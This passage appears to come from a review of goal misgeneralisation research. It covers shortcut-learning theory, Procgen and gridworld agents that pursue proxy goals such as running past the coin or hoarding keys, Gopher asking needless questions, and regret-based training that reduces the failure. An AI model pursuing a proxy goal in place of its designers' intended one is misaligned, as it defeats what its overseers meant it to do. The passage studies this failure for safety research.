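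The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to approach zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share is constant, the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the shortcut, and has a separate group of neurons for each. So the early preference for the shortcut is well established, but not always permanent.

The stacked-image result also appears to have exceptions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks do attend to the photographs under a method that treats the top-ranked directions in the network as its most important features. However, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which transformers, the networks behind language models, had such a strong simplicity bias that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers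 failed to learn.

Simplicity in this sense cannot explain the two-door example, because both signals need only one cut. Strength and frequency matter there. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives a condition that combines them for very wide networks. The shortcut dominates early training when its strength times (2m − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, where m is the share of examples that fit the shortcut. The same rule holds for the two-weight learner if we measure strength by a² and b². With a = 2 and b = 1, the proxy leads at the start of training if conflicts make up less than 37.5% of cases.

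### Starving the other feature

The slower feature often can't overcome an early lead because of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for a case where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network soon uses the common feature to classify the examples correctly, which leaves little error from which to learn the rarer one.

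In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues generalised the idea. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified, linear model of a network when two features differ in strength and appear in the same examples.

The two-weight learner shows the same effect. When its training score reaches 5, the proxy contributes 4 and the true signal contributes 1. Without the proxy, the true signal would have to contribute all 5 to reach the same success rate. At a score of 5, the factor P(1 − P) has fallen from 0.25 to 0.0066, so the true signal's weight grows about 38 times more slowly than at the start. With a proxy of strength 3, the true signal's share of the score would be a tenth instead of a fifth.

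Pezeshki and colleagues triggered the effect with a small change to the data. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. They then shifted the data just enough for a straight line to separate the clusters, and the network ignored one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curve. A penalty on large outputs did, because it kept the other coordinate from becoming so dominant.

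### When the true feature is enough

Starvation explains why a network might stop learning once a shortcut has removed the error. It is harder to explain why a network keeps a shortcut that sometimes fails, even though another feature is simple and always right.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with almost the same task as the two-door example, including some conflict cases. Its analysis uses the margin, which is the lowest score the correct answer gets on any training example when the overall size of the weights is fixed. If a linear classifier can fit its training data perfectly, gradient descent on the log-loss eventually approaches the weights with the largest margin. Without conflict cases, those weights are proportional to (a, b), so the learner keeps using the proxy however long it trains. If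 training includes any conflict cases, the margin is largest when the proxy's weight is zero.

Training may take an impractically long time to reach a solution that ignores the proxy. In the first few steps the learner comes to rely on the proxy because it fits most examples, and the gradients then shrink before later steps can undo this. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the proxy's influence, relative to the true feature's, fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving that influence means squaring the training time, say from a thousand steps to a million. The influence fades more slowly when the correlation is stronger. They call this a statistical skew. To isolate it in real networks, they duplicated the examples that the proxy fits until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The copies added no new information, but the networks came to rely more on the proxy.

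Nagarajan and colleagues also found a geometric skew, which persists even with unlimited training. In real data, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples with the core feature, perhaps because a bigger sample contains more difficult cases. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the core feature only for the few exceptions. For a defined class of easy tasks, they proved that a linear classifier relies on the shortcut only if at least one of the two skews is present. Nobody has proved a comparable result for agents.

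Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added noise to the linear task. One input always equals the label. A second, the shortcut, is ten times as strong but matches the label in only 90% of examples. Another 298 inputs are random. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, then tested it on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The classifier fitted its training data perfectly but scored below 40% on the new data. It was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training set.

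The classifier had used the shortcut for the majority of examples and memorised the exceptions from their random inputs. Because the shortcut is so strong, this solution needs smaller weights than one that relies mainly on the true feature. The two-weight learner has no spare inputs with which to memorise exceptions, so conflict cases eventually force it to use the true signal. Both setups contain the correct reward information, but the learner in Puli and colleagues' setup can fit it while still relying on the proxy.

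Puli and colleagues blamed the preference for large margins and proposed loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin. They proved that a linear classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the true feature in their task. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete. In its linear model, a classifier trained to minimise squared error on the labels gives more weight to features from the larger groups of examples, even with a strong penalty on large outputs.

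The results are compatible because the data differ. In Puli and colleagues' data, the true feature is the same for every member of a class, so equal margins are possible. Lim and colleagues' examples vary within each group, so no linear classifier can give them all the same margin. When they made that variation very small, the effect of group size disappeared. Margin control may therefore work less well on real images, where objects of one class vary widely.

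How strongly a linear learner prefers the wrong feature also depends on the data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data in which both features were noisy and amplified the shortcut up to 64 times. Linear models remained relatively unbiased, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear preference for the more available feature, and deeper networks preferred it more strongly.

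This qualifies the two-door example, where signal strength alone badly biases a linear learner. The signals in that example always agree in training, so nothing in the data can correct the bias. The features in Hermann and colleagues' data vary partly independently, and a linear model can use the cases where they disagree to cancel the amplification. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly finds that a linear model's reliance on a shortcut depends on how the features vary together and on how strongly training penalises large weights.

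### The optimiser and the amount of data

Recent work also casts doubt on the idea that all forms of gradient descent share a single bias. Suppose the two-weight learner changed both weights by the same amount at each step, as a simplified version of the optimiser Adam would. Its weights would be equal, and at a training score of 5 the conflict score would be −1.67 instead of −3. Success in conflict would rise from 4.7% to 15.9%, so the learner would still usually follow the proxy.

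*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds a difference in the same direction for real networks. Plain gradient descent learned a straight boundary between clusters of points, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible and held up better under some shifts. Switching to Adam did not help in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, however, so it is not a general cure. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, which learns all components of a simple linear task at the same speed instead of starting with the strongest. The paper warns that faster learning may still come with more reliance on spurious features. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats competition between shortcuts and true features as established and studies how it differs between update rules.

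The step size also matters. In experiments with coloured digits, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that large steps can reset a neuron's growing reliance on colour. This probably happens because a digit whose colour points to the wrong label produces a large error, so the remedy works only if training includes such digits.

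In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a learner as choosing the shortest total description of its training data, made up of a description of the rule and the information needed to correct the rule's errors. In their model, as in Elliott and colleagues' formula, adding more data moves the learner to the more complex rule only if the simpler one does worse in training.

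Marty and colleagues also predict an upper limit, because with enough data it can become worthwhile to learn complicated cues that identify where each example came from, and these may fail in a new environment. In their tests, the label depended on a digit's shape, colour was the simple shortcut, and small watermarks were the complicated cue. As data grew, the features the networks relied on changed in the predicted order.

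## Demonstrations in games and gridworlds

Unlike an image classifier, which gives a single answer, an agent can act for hundreds of steps and so pursue a wrong goal skilfully. In 2021, a group at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme on AI risk, set out to produce agents that did this. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented four examples, and *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) described the experiments in full. Rohin Shah of DeepMind later suggested the name "goal misgeneralisation", which the group adopted for the 2022 version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues.

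All four examples use Procgen, a collection of simple video games with algorithmically generated levels. A neural network picks each move from the current screen image and is trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Training usually ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network has no memory, so any goal it seems to have must come from how it reacts to the current image.

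### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, not to give them the wrong goal. The coin was already at the far right of every level. Koch and colleagues kept this placement in training and changed only the test, where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. Because the original game already had the correlation between the coin and the far right, CoinRun is better evidence than most examples that ordinary training setups contain perfect proxies.

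The agent's run past the coin shows that varied levels and a perfect proxy are enough for the failure to occur with this network and algorithm, but it does not identify the inductive bias responsible. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent prefers a goal that is simple in terms of its actions, such as "move right", which it can pursue without recognising any object.

They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time, and tested them all on levels with random coins. They counted capability failures, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal failures, where it reached the end without the coin. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post noticed that 2% cut goal failures to about a third, while capability failures became more common. The commenter guessed that a few random coins teach the agent that running right isn't enough before it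 has the skill to do anything better.

The agents that still failed after this training had met coins away from the end, so the proxy does not have to match the reward perfectly. Under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, with at most 2% distinguishing levels and a threshold of 5%, a policy that runs past every stray coin still counts as well trained. Training could have produced such a policy, but the size of the drop in failures shows that it mostly produced something better.

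The two-weight learner recovered much more slowly than the CoinRun agent from the same share of conflict cases. This may be partly because it almost never succeeded in those cases, so they had little effect on its weights. An agent that runs to the right in CoinRun often hits the coin by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59% of 50,000 test levels. At P = 0.59, the factor P(1 − P) is 0.24, more than five times the two-weight learner's 0.045 in conflict cases. The comparison is rough, because 59% is an average and the agent may always succeed on some levels and never on others.

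A success rate of 59% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *CoinRun* compares its agent with one that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. Langosco and colleagues compare theirs with an agent that cannot see the coin. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end reached it more often than that baseline agent would. The coin seems to influence them a little, so "run to the end" is only an approximate description of what they learned.

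Shah and colleagues varied the coin's distance from the end of the level instead of how often it moved. They trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then collected coins placed throughout the level. So the coin did not have to be far from the end for the agent to learn the intended goal, at least when its position varied in every training level. Their evidence is a set of videos, some labelled as cherry-picked and others as randomly selected. The videos show that an agent can learn the goal this way, but not how reliably. Later experiments varied the share of training cases that distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one, and did so in much smaller steps.

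### Two mazes

In Maze I, the agent is a mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is always in the top right corner during training. When Koch and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and increased the size of that region from 1 to 16. The mouse ignored the cheese less often as the region grew.

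The simplicity of the actions is a less convincing explanation for Maze I than for CoinRun, though Koch and colleagues use it for both. An agent that only ever pressed "up" and "right" would get stuck at the first dead end, so reaching the corner takes path-finding. A commenter on the group's post similarly wrote that finding the top right corner seems much more complex than always moving right. The behaviour the mouse learned requires about as much navigation as the intended goal and differs mainly in the destination. An agent can therefore adopt a proxy that is more complex than a crude habit of movement, although a fixed destination may still be easier to learn than one the agent has to find in the picture.

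Maze II removes position as a clue by putting the training reward, a yellow line, in a random place. In the test, the agent has to choose between a yellow gem, which matches the line's colour, and a red line, which matches its shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. In the 2021 version of the experiment, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then chose a yellow star over a red gem. This rules out a general preference for gems, while colour explains the choices in both versions. Later work has looked for the cause in the colour channels of the image.

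Whether Maze II shows a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Yellow and line-shaped always coincided in training, so the reward was equally correct for a designer who wanted yellow objects and for one who wanted lines. When the two features were separated, the agent consistently chose yellow, though nothing in the reward required it. This would disappoint only the designer who wanted lines, so the experiment is better evidence that a strong bias exists than that the bias is harmful.

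### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett proposed the fourth example in 2019, two years before the group ran it. The agent explores a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and it opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there are twice as many keys as chests.

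Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests. Every key can open a chest, so an agent that gathers all three keys and visits chests along the way can earn the maximum reward of 3. A test level with six keys and three chests has the same maximum, but three of the keys are useless. Barnett predicted that an agent would learn to collect keys, because keys limited its reward in training, and would keep collecting them when they were plentiful.

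The trained agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen, until the episode ended.

This proxy never matched the reward exactly. An agent that collected keys and avoided chests would have earned nothing in training, so "collect keys" can't be all the agent learned. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would explain much of the same behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reused the game and also found it difficult to define a proxy goal, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying instead. The agent could reach at most three chests in their distinguishing levels, so an agent with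 more than three keys was probably prioritising keys too much.

The harm varies widely between episodes. In Koch and colleagues' setup, each step of delay reduces a later reward by 0.1%, so a 50-step detour for useless keys reduces the agent's subsequent reward by only about 5%. An agent that chases the icons in its inventory, however, loses all the reward from the remaining chests. Koch and colleagues report that the average reward was much lower in the test than in training, but this comparison would exaggerate the failure if the test levels had fewer chests to open. Comparing the agent's score with the best possible score in the same levels would avoid this problem. Barnett had suggested a similar approach, which was to write one agent that collects keys optimally and another that opens chests optimally, then see which of them the trained agent resembles.

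Still, Barnett named the proxy in Keys and Chests before anyone had trained the agent. Explanations of the CoinRun result came afterwards, when it was easy to find a reason why running right is simpler. Keys and Chests is therefore some evidence that an observer can predict a learner's bias from the structure of a task. Langosco and colleagues point out that keys offer more frequent signs of progress than opened chests do.

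### When training contains the answer

Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues' environment of apples, monsters and shields, went further because its training included evidence against the proxy from the start. A shield protects the agent from one monster, and the contact destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters therefore run out over a long episode, which makes shields useless from then on.

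Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes of 25 steps, then let it act for 200. It collected shields early on, as it should, but it never switched completely to apples and was still picking up many shields after the last monster had gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps switched mainly to apples once the monsters were gone.

In principle, the first agent could have learned to do the same from its rewards, and it could see the whole grid, including any remaining monsters. A person with the same experience would probably work out that shields matter only because of monsters. But reinforcement learning strengthens actions that tend to precede a higher total reward, such as picking up a shield when monsters are nearby. The agent had little practice without monsters, so training did little to weaken the habit in that situation. This example suggests that correct rewards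 can fail to prevent the problem, even when they contain enough information to identify the intended goal. The learner also needs enough experience of situations in which the two goals require different actions.

The comparison is also unusually well controlled, because the agents trained with the same reward in the same world but with different episode lengths. Longer episodes reduced the failure, which supports the view that missing experience caused it in this setup.

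### Learning that never stops

In all of these examples, the researchers trained an agent, stopped training, and then changed something. Tree Gridworld tests whether continued learning prevents goal misgeneralisation by letting the agent correct a wrong goal once that goal reduces its reward. The agent learns continuously in a single world, with no separate test phase. It earns reward by chopping down trees, and new trees appear faster when more trees remain.

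Suppose the forest can replace ten trees a day and the agent can at first chop only five. Chopping as fast as possible is then also the best long-term policy, because the forest always recovers. Once the agent can chop twenty a day, the same policy destroys the forest. Chopping as fast as possible stops being the way to get the most wood in the long run because the agent becomes more skilled, without any outside change to the environment.

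The agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment chopped the trees to extinction, but they eventually grew back and the agent recovered. In *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, an online discussion of the paper, the researchers point out that a small rule change to stop extinct trees from returning would have made the mistake permanent. They also argue that continual learning makes little difference in general, because whenever a system acts, its present situation is a test and all its earlier experience is its training.

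A critic in the same discussion replied that this is a capability failure, because the agent lacked foresight and had to make a mistake once to learn from it. The critic added that its later success was rather impressive for a simple learner. This describes the agent fairly, but its recovery is evidence against calling the failure one of capability. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that an agent be able to achieve the intended goal after a little further tuning, and this agent apparently did so once it had experienced the shortage. The example is still less alarming than it first sounds, because the environment allowed a second chance and the agent corrected the error through continual learning, although that learning didn't prevent the initial failure.

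### Ten examples in a prompt

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) also reports goal misgeneralisation without any reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten sample dialogues in which it had to work out an expression such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, it first asked the user for the values of the unknowns and then gave the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns.

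Gopher read these dialogues as part of its input, and its weights did not change. It then received expressions with no unknowns, one, or three. At least three rules fit the ten samples:

- Ask exactly two questions, then answer.
- Ask about each unknown, then answer.
- Ask about each unknown, but always ask at least one question.

Gopher asked the right questions when the expression had one or three unknowns, which excludes the first rule. When there were no unknowns, it asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before answering, so the second rule is excluded too. The third rule fits all of these results. The sample dialogues could not have contradicted it, because every expression in them had at least one unknown.

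Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, so it had learned more than a fixed script. This weakens the objection, from the critic who also objected to Tree Gridworld, that it is awkward to attribute goals to a language model and that the example shows only faulty pattern-matching. The failure is mild, though, because the user still gets an answer after a needless question. The example is useful mainly because Gopher picked up the task without reinforcement learning or even weight updates. Its earlier training on text must have shaped how it processed the samples, so optimisation still played a part.

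### Three weights and two choices

The flight-booking assistant is even simpler because it has no neural network. It only has to find weights for price, stops and night flights that reproduce the user's two past decisions, both times choosing a non-stop flight over one with a stop.

Each choice requires only that the chosen flight score higher than the rejected one. A weight of −5 on stops puts a non-stop flight five points ahead of one with a single stop. The faulty weights have the wrong signs on price (1 instead of −1) and night flights (2 instead of −3). The two past choices would have exposed this error only if the rejected flight had gained more than five points from a higher price or a night departure. It never did, so the penalty for stops settled both choices despite the wrong signs.

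The program is competent even when it books the worst flight on the next list, because it compares every flight and correctly picks the one with the highest score. The feedback it received was also correct, since the user did prefer those two flights.

One more example could have prevented this. If the user had chosen the cheaper of two non-stop daytime flights, only a negative weight on price would have reproduced that choice, so the search would have rejected the faulty weights. A hundred more choices that could be explained by the number of stops alone would not have helped.

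The weights the program returns depend on the order in which it searches. If it tries −1 for price before 1, it may find the correct set and stop. This order is the program's inductive bias, and a programmer can read it in the code. The example proves that a learner with three weights can fail this way, but whether it does depends on a detail that would be invisible in a large network.

A more recent example replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a policy made of a sequence of simple tests on what the agent observes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained one in a small gridworld where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. The tree solved the task but did not learn to head for the goal wherever it lies. Anyone can see this by reading the tree, without having to move the goal, which is an advantage of trees. It is less clear that the example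 is goal misgeneralisation. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, so the tree may only encode one route through one map. If such an agent walked into lava on a new map, that would be a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues' requirement for varied training is meant to exclude this kind of memorised route.

### How hard the researchers had to search

Researchers went looking for these examples, which qualifies how persuasive they look together. The Procgen researchers designed their experiments to produce the failure and show it as clearly as possible. Rohin Shah gave a frank account of the other set in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, where he went through the examples one by one from memory after someone asked how much "coaxing" they had needed.

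The researchers knew from the beginning which failure they wanted Monster Gridworld to show, but the environment took a good deal of adjustment. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version the agent seemed to wander at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning a route had little benefit. Shah thought they had probably solved this with fewer items or a larger grid.

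Tree Gridworld began as a continual-learning version of the same game, with shields. The researchers tried for a long time but could not find an algorithm that worked, and the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. Once they removed the shields, the game needed only a little tuning. The arithmetic dialogue worked immediately, as did two examples from existing systems: the agent that followed a misleading partner around a three-dimensional world, and InstructGPT's advice on robbing a shop.

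The researchers also tried many ideas that never reached the paper. For example, they suspected that a language model that had summarised news articles might learn that stating facts about the real world is important, and would then invent facts when summarising essays that had none. It did sometimes invent facts, but Shah's overall impression was that the model was behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

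Most of the difficulties that Shah recalls therefore came from a lack of skill. The agents that wandered, the agents that never learned to collect shields and the model that wrote strange summaries had not learned to pursue any goal well, whether the intended one or the proxy. Only the agent that ran from monsters had found another way to earn reward. In 2022, it seems to have been harder to train small agents to stay competent in a new situation than to give them a wrong goal. Shah agreed at the time that competent misgeneralisation was not the usual outcome in most unfamiliar situations, but did not expect this to remain true as systems became more general and more capable.

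Searching through many setups for a failure does not weaken a claim that some condition is unnecessary. One program without deep learning that books the wrong flight is enough to show that the failure does not require deep learning, however many other programs behaved well. Claims that certain conditions are sufficient are much more vulnerable. The discarded versions of Monster Gridworld probably also had short episodes and a useful shield, but they did not produce the failure, so those two features are probably not sufficient. An accurate statement of the sufficient condition would have to include the speed of the monsters, the spacing of the items, and anything else that the researchers adjusted and Shah had forgotten.

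Counting published examples can't show how common the failure is, because the count doesn't include how many setups were tried. If one team tries three setups and another tries three hundred, and each publishes three failures, their papers may look equally convincing. Shah and colleagues invited other researchers to add cases to a public spreadsheet, which helps show what forms the failure takes but not how often it occurs. They also asked for research into how likely it is in practice. Brown and Young moved in that direction by training agents with more than 100 training pipelines and testing each on more than 250 new environments, to look for patterns across a whole population of agents.

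This problem affects CoinRun's training setup least, because its levels had the coin at the end years before anyone used them to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. But researchers still chose the test deliberately. Had they moved the enemies instead of the coin, they would have seen a capable agent collecting coins.

Four conditions might seem necessary for goal misgeneralisation: a perfect correlation between the two goals in training, deep learning, reinforcement learning, and a test phase separate from training. The table shows which of these each example lacks.

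| Example | What it lacks | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | None of the four | The agent runs past the coin to the end |
| CoinRun, random coin 2% of the time | Perfect correlation | The same, about a third as often |
| Maze I, cheese always in the corner | None of the four | The mouse goes to the corner without the cheese |
| Maze II | None of the four | The agent follows colour, which is wrong if the designer wanted shape |
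| Keys and Chests | Perfect correlation | The agent collects keys it cannot use |
| Monster Gridworld | Perfect correlation | The agent collects shields after the monsters have gone |
| Tree Gridworld | Separate test phase | The agent chops the trees to extinction, then recovers |
| Arithmetic dialogue | Reinforcement learning | The model asks a question when it needs no information |
| Flight-booking assistant | Deep learning and reinforcement learning | With weights that fit both past choices, the program books the worst flight |

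## How often the two goals must come apart in training

The Monster Gridworld agent and some of the CoinRun agents that had seen a few moved coins pursued the wrong goal even though their training contained some evidence against it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much contrary evidence an agent needs to avoid this. They built three gridworlds with an adjustable share of distinguishing levels and trained agents at shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For comparison, they also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others on only distinguishing levels.

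### Three mazes

In each gridworld, a mouse moves through a maze of 13 × 13 cells, about a quarter of which are walls. An episode lasts at most 128 steps.

- **Cheese in the Corner** is a version of Maze I. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in the maze in the others.
- **Cheese on a Dish** adds a dish. The cheese lies on it in non-distinguishing levels and usually somewhere else in the others. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses the cheese for good.
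- **Keys and Chests** gives a reward of 1 for each chest the mouse opens. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The mouse receives the whole maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, including one grid each for the walls, its own position and the cheese, and six identical grids for the dish. The researchers added the extra copies to make the mouse more likely to follow the dish.

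Like Langosco and colleagues, the researchers used PPO and a memoryless version of IMPALA, a network design for game-playing agents. In ordinary training, each round of learning used 256 new levels from a fixed mix. After training, the researchers measured the agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels. Walls sometimes cut off the cheese, so no agent could get a perfect score. The highest return to expect is therefore that of the agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

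The agents seem to have earned low returns on distinguishing levels because they pursued the proxy goal, not because they lacked skill. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and when their return on distinguishing levels was low, their score on the proxy goal was high. The one exception was in Keys and Chests, where agents trained only with plentiful keys did worse when keys were scarce.

### Thresholds under ordinary training

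| Environment | Training steps | Random seeds | Share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 200 million | 8 | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 200 million | 3 | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 400 million | 5 | About 10% |

These results, like the CoinRun runs with a few moved coins, show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals are not perfectly correlated in training. In Cheese in the Corner with 1% distinguishing levels, each round of training covers 256 levels for 128 steps each, and typically only two or three of those levels are distinguishing. Over 200 million steps, training covers about 1.6 million levels, of which about 16,000 are distinguishing. The reward was correct in all of them, but the agent still learned to go to the corner.

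The theorem these experiments test shows only that such a policy can exist, but in the experiments a standard algorithm learned one.

The thresholds are rough, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues give them to the nearest power of ten and the one for Cheese on a Dish is based on three seeds. The change from failure to success is also gradual. The researchers took one trained mouse from each Cheese in the Corner setting and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Mice trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels did well in more of these positions, though they still did poorly in some. An agent trained near the threshold may therefore pursue the intended goal in some levels and the proxy in others.

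### Why the percentage does not carry over

The evidence doesn't support a fixed target, such as 10%, for the share of training in which the two goals differ. The share needed varies by a factor of ten even across the three environments, and in CoinRun 2% was enough to cut goal failures to about a third.

The threshold can also move within a single environment. When the researchers gave the dish one grid instead of six, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Extra grids made failure much more likely, although they contained no new information and the mazes and reward stayed the same. The two-weight learner suggests why. Six identical signals of strength 1 that point to the same door have the same effect as one signal of strength √6, or about 2.4. Repeating a proxy in the input therefore strengthens it, and the agent needs more evidence against it. To predict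 whether training will fail, a designer would need to know both the share of distinguishing levels and how strongly the network responds to each feature.

The number of distinguishing levels doesn't provide a universal threshold either. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents in the two cheese environments each trained on about 16,000 such levels, which was enough in Cheese on a Dish but not in Cheese in the Corner.

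Training for longer had a limited effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the failure gradually disappeared. By the end, the agent had met about 12,000 distinguishing levels, not far from the 16,000 that had been enough at a share of 1%, so longer training may have worked by supplying more of them. The extra training helped less as the share fell below 0.1%.

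Any threshold therefore applies only to a particular length of training. Elliott and colleagues' agent headed for the corner region at first, so anyone who stopped training then would have concluded that placing the cheese randomly in even a large majority of episodes was not enough.

### Choosing levels by regret

If levels that distinguish the two goals are too rare, training could repeat them. The regret theorem assumes an ideal adversary that finds these levels, but real training can only approximate such an adversary.

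Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that choose levels by regret. The simpler one, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of round:

1. In about two-thirds of rounds, it draws new levels from the ordinary training mix and runs the current agent on them without any learning. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
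2. In the remaining rounds, it draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them, and updates their regret estimates.

A corner-seeking mouse has high regret in a distinguishing level and almost none in the others. Even if only one new level in a thousand is distinguishing, that level enters the buffer and the mouse may train on it many times, whereas under ordinary training it would appear in only one round. Once the mouse has learned to reach the cheese there, its regret in that level falls and another level can take its place in the buffer.

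The second method, ACCEL, also copies its training levels and makes 12 random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many distinguishing levels from one.

Both methods prevented the failure at shares of distinguishing levels where ordinary training did not. In Cheese in the Corner, every version succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact knowledge of the agent's regret was the most effective, preventing the failure in all three environments at every share above zero. At the lowest share, 1 in 100,000, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels in each of the cheese environments. A few distinguishing levels can therefore be enough if training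 repeatedly uses them and close copies of them.

The comparison slightly favours the regret-based methods, because they use extra computation to run the agent on levels it does not learn from. In the cheese environments, training an agent took about 80 minutes with these methods and 40 with ordinary training. The extra computation does not explain the whole difference, because at the lower shares in Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

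Neither method can help if there are no distinguishing levels to find. But when ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, it created its own distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even at a share of zero. Distinguishing levels do not always have to be varied. In another experiment, they only had cheese within a small region around the corner, and the regret-based methods still sometimes produced a mouse that found cheese throughout the maze.

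Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable levels then made up about 80% of the buffer for most training mixes. The agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner, so this was a capability failure.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. A shortest-path algorithm finds it for the cheese mazes, and for Keys and Chests a program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Most real tasks have no such method. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever had there.

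With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Suppose a level has three chests within reach, but the mouse spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest in every attempt. Its highest and average returns are both about 1, so its estimated regret is about 0, although its true regret is close to 2. The method therefore does not favour this level. In the Keys and Chests runs, ACCEL did not select distinguishing levels more often than chance, and it probably made matters worse by copying the levels it had wrongly chosen.

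This weakness is particularly serious for goal misgeneralisation. An agent that pursues the proxy more consistently is less likely to get a high return by accident, so its estimated regret is smaller. The method may therefore miss the failure when the wrong goal is most firmly established.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) later tried to improve the estimate in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They studied mazes in which a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so that the agent must fetch a key first. They point out that estimates based on the highest return overlook such levels, because the agent rarely succeeds in them. At each step, their alternative adds the reward already earned to the agent's own prediction of future reward. If this total falls, the agent has probably made a mistake, and the size of the fall counts towards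 its regret. They found that this estimate outperformed the existing ones.

Their predictions can be too optimistic, however, which would give impossible levels high scores, so any level the agent has never solved gets a score of zero. This rule is reasonable when the aim is to teach skills. But if a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the cheese in some level, that level also gets a zero, and training may discard the evidence most needed to correct the mouse's goal.

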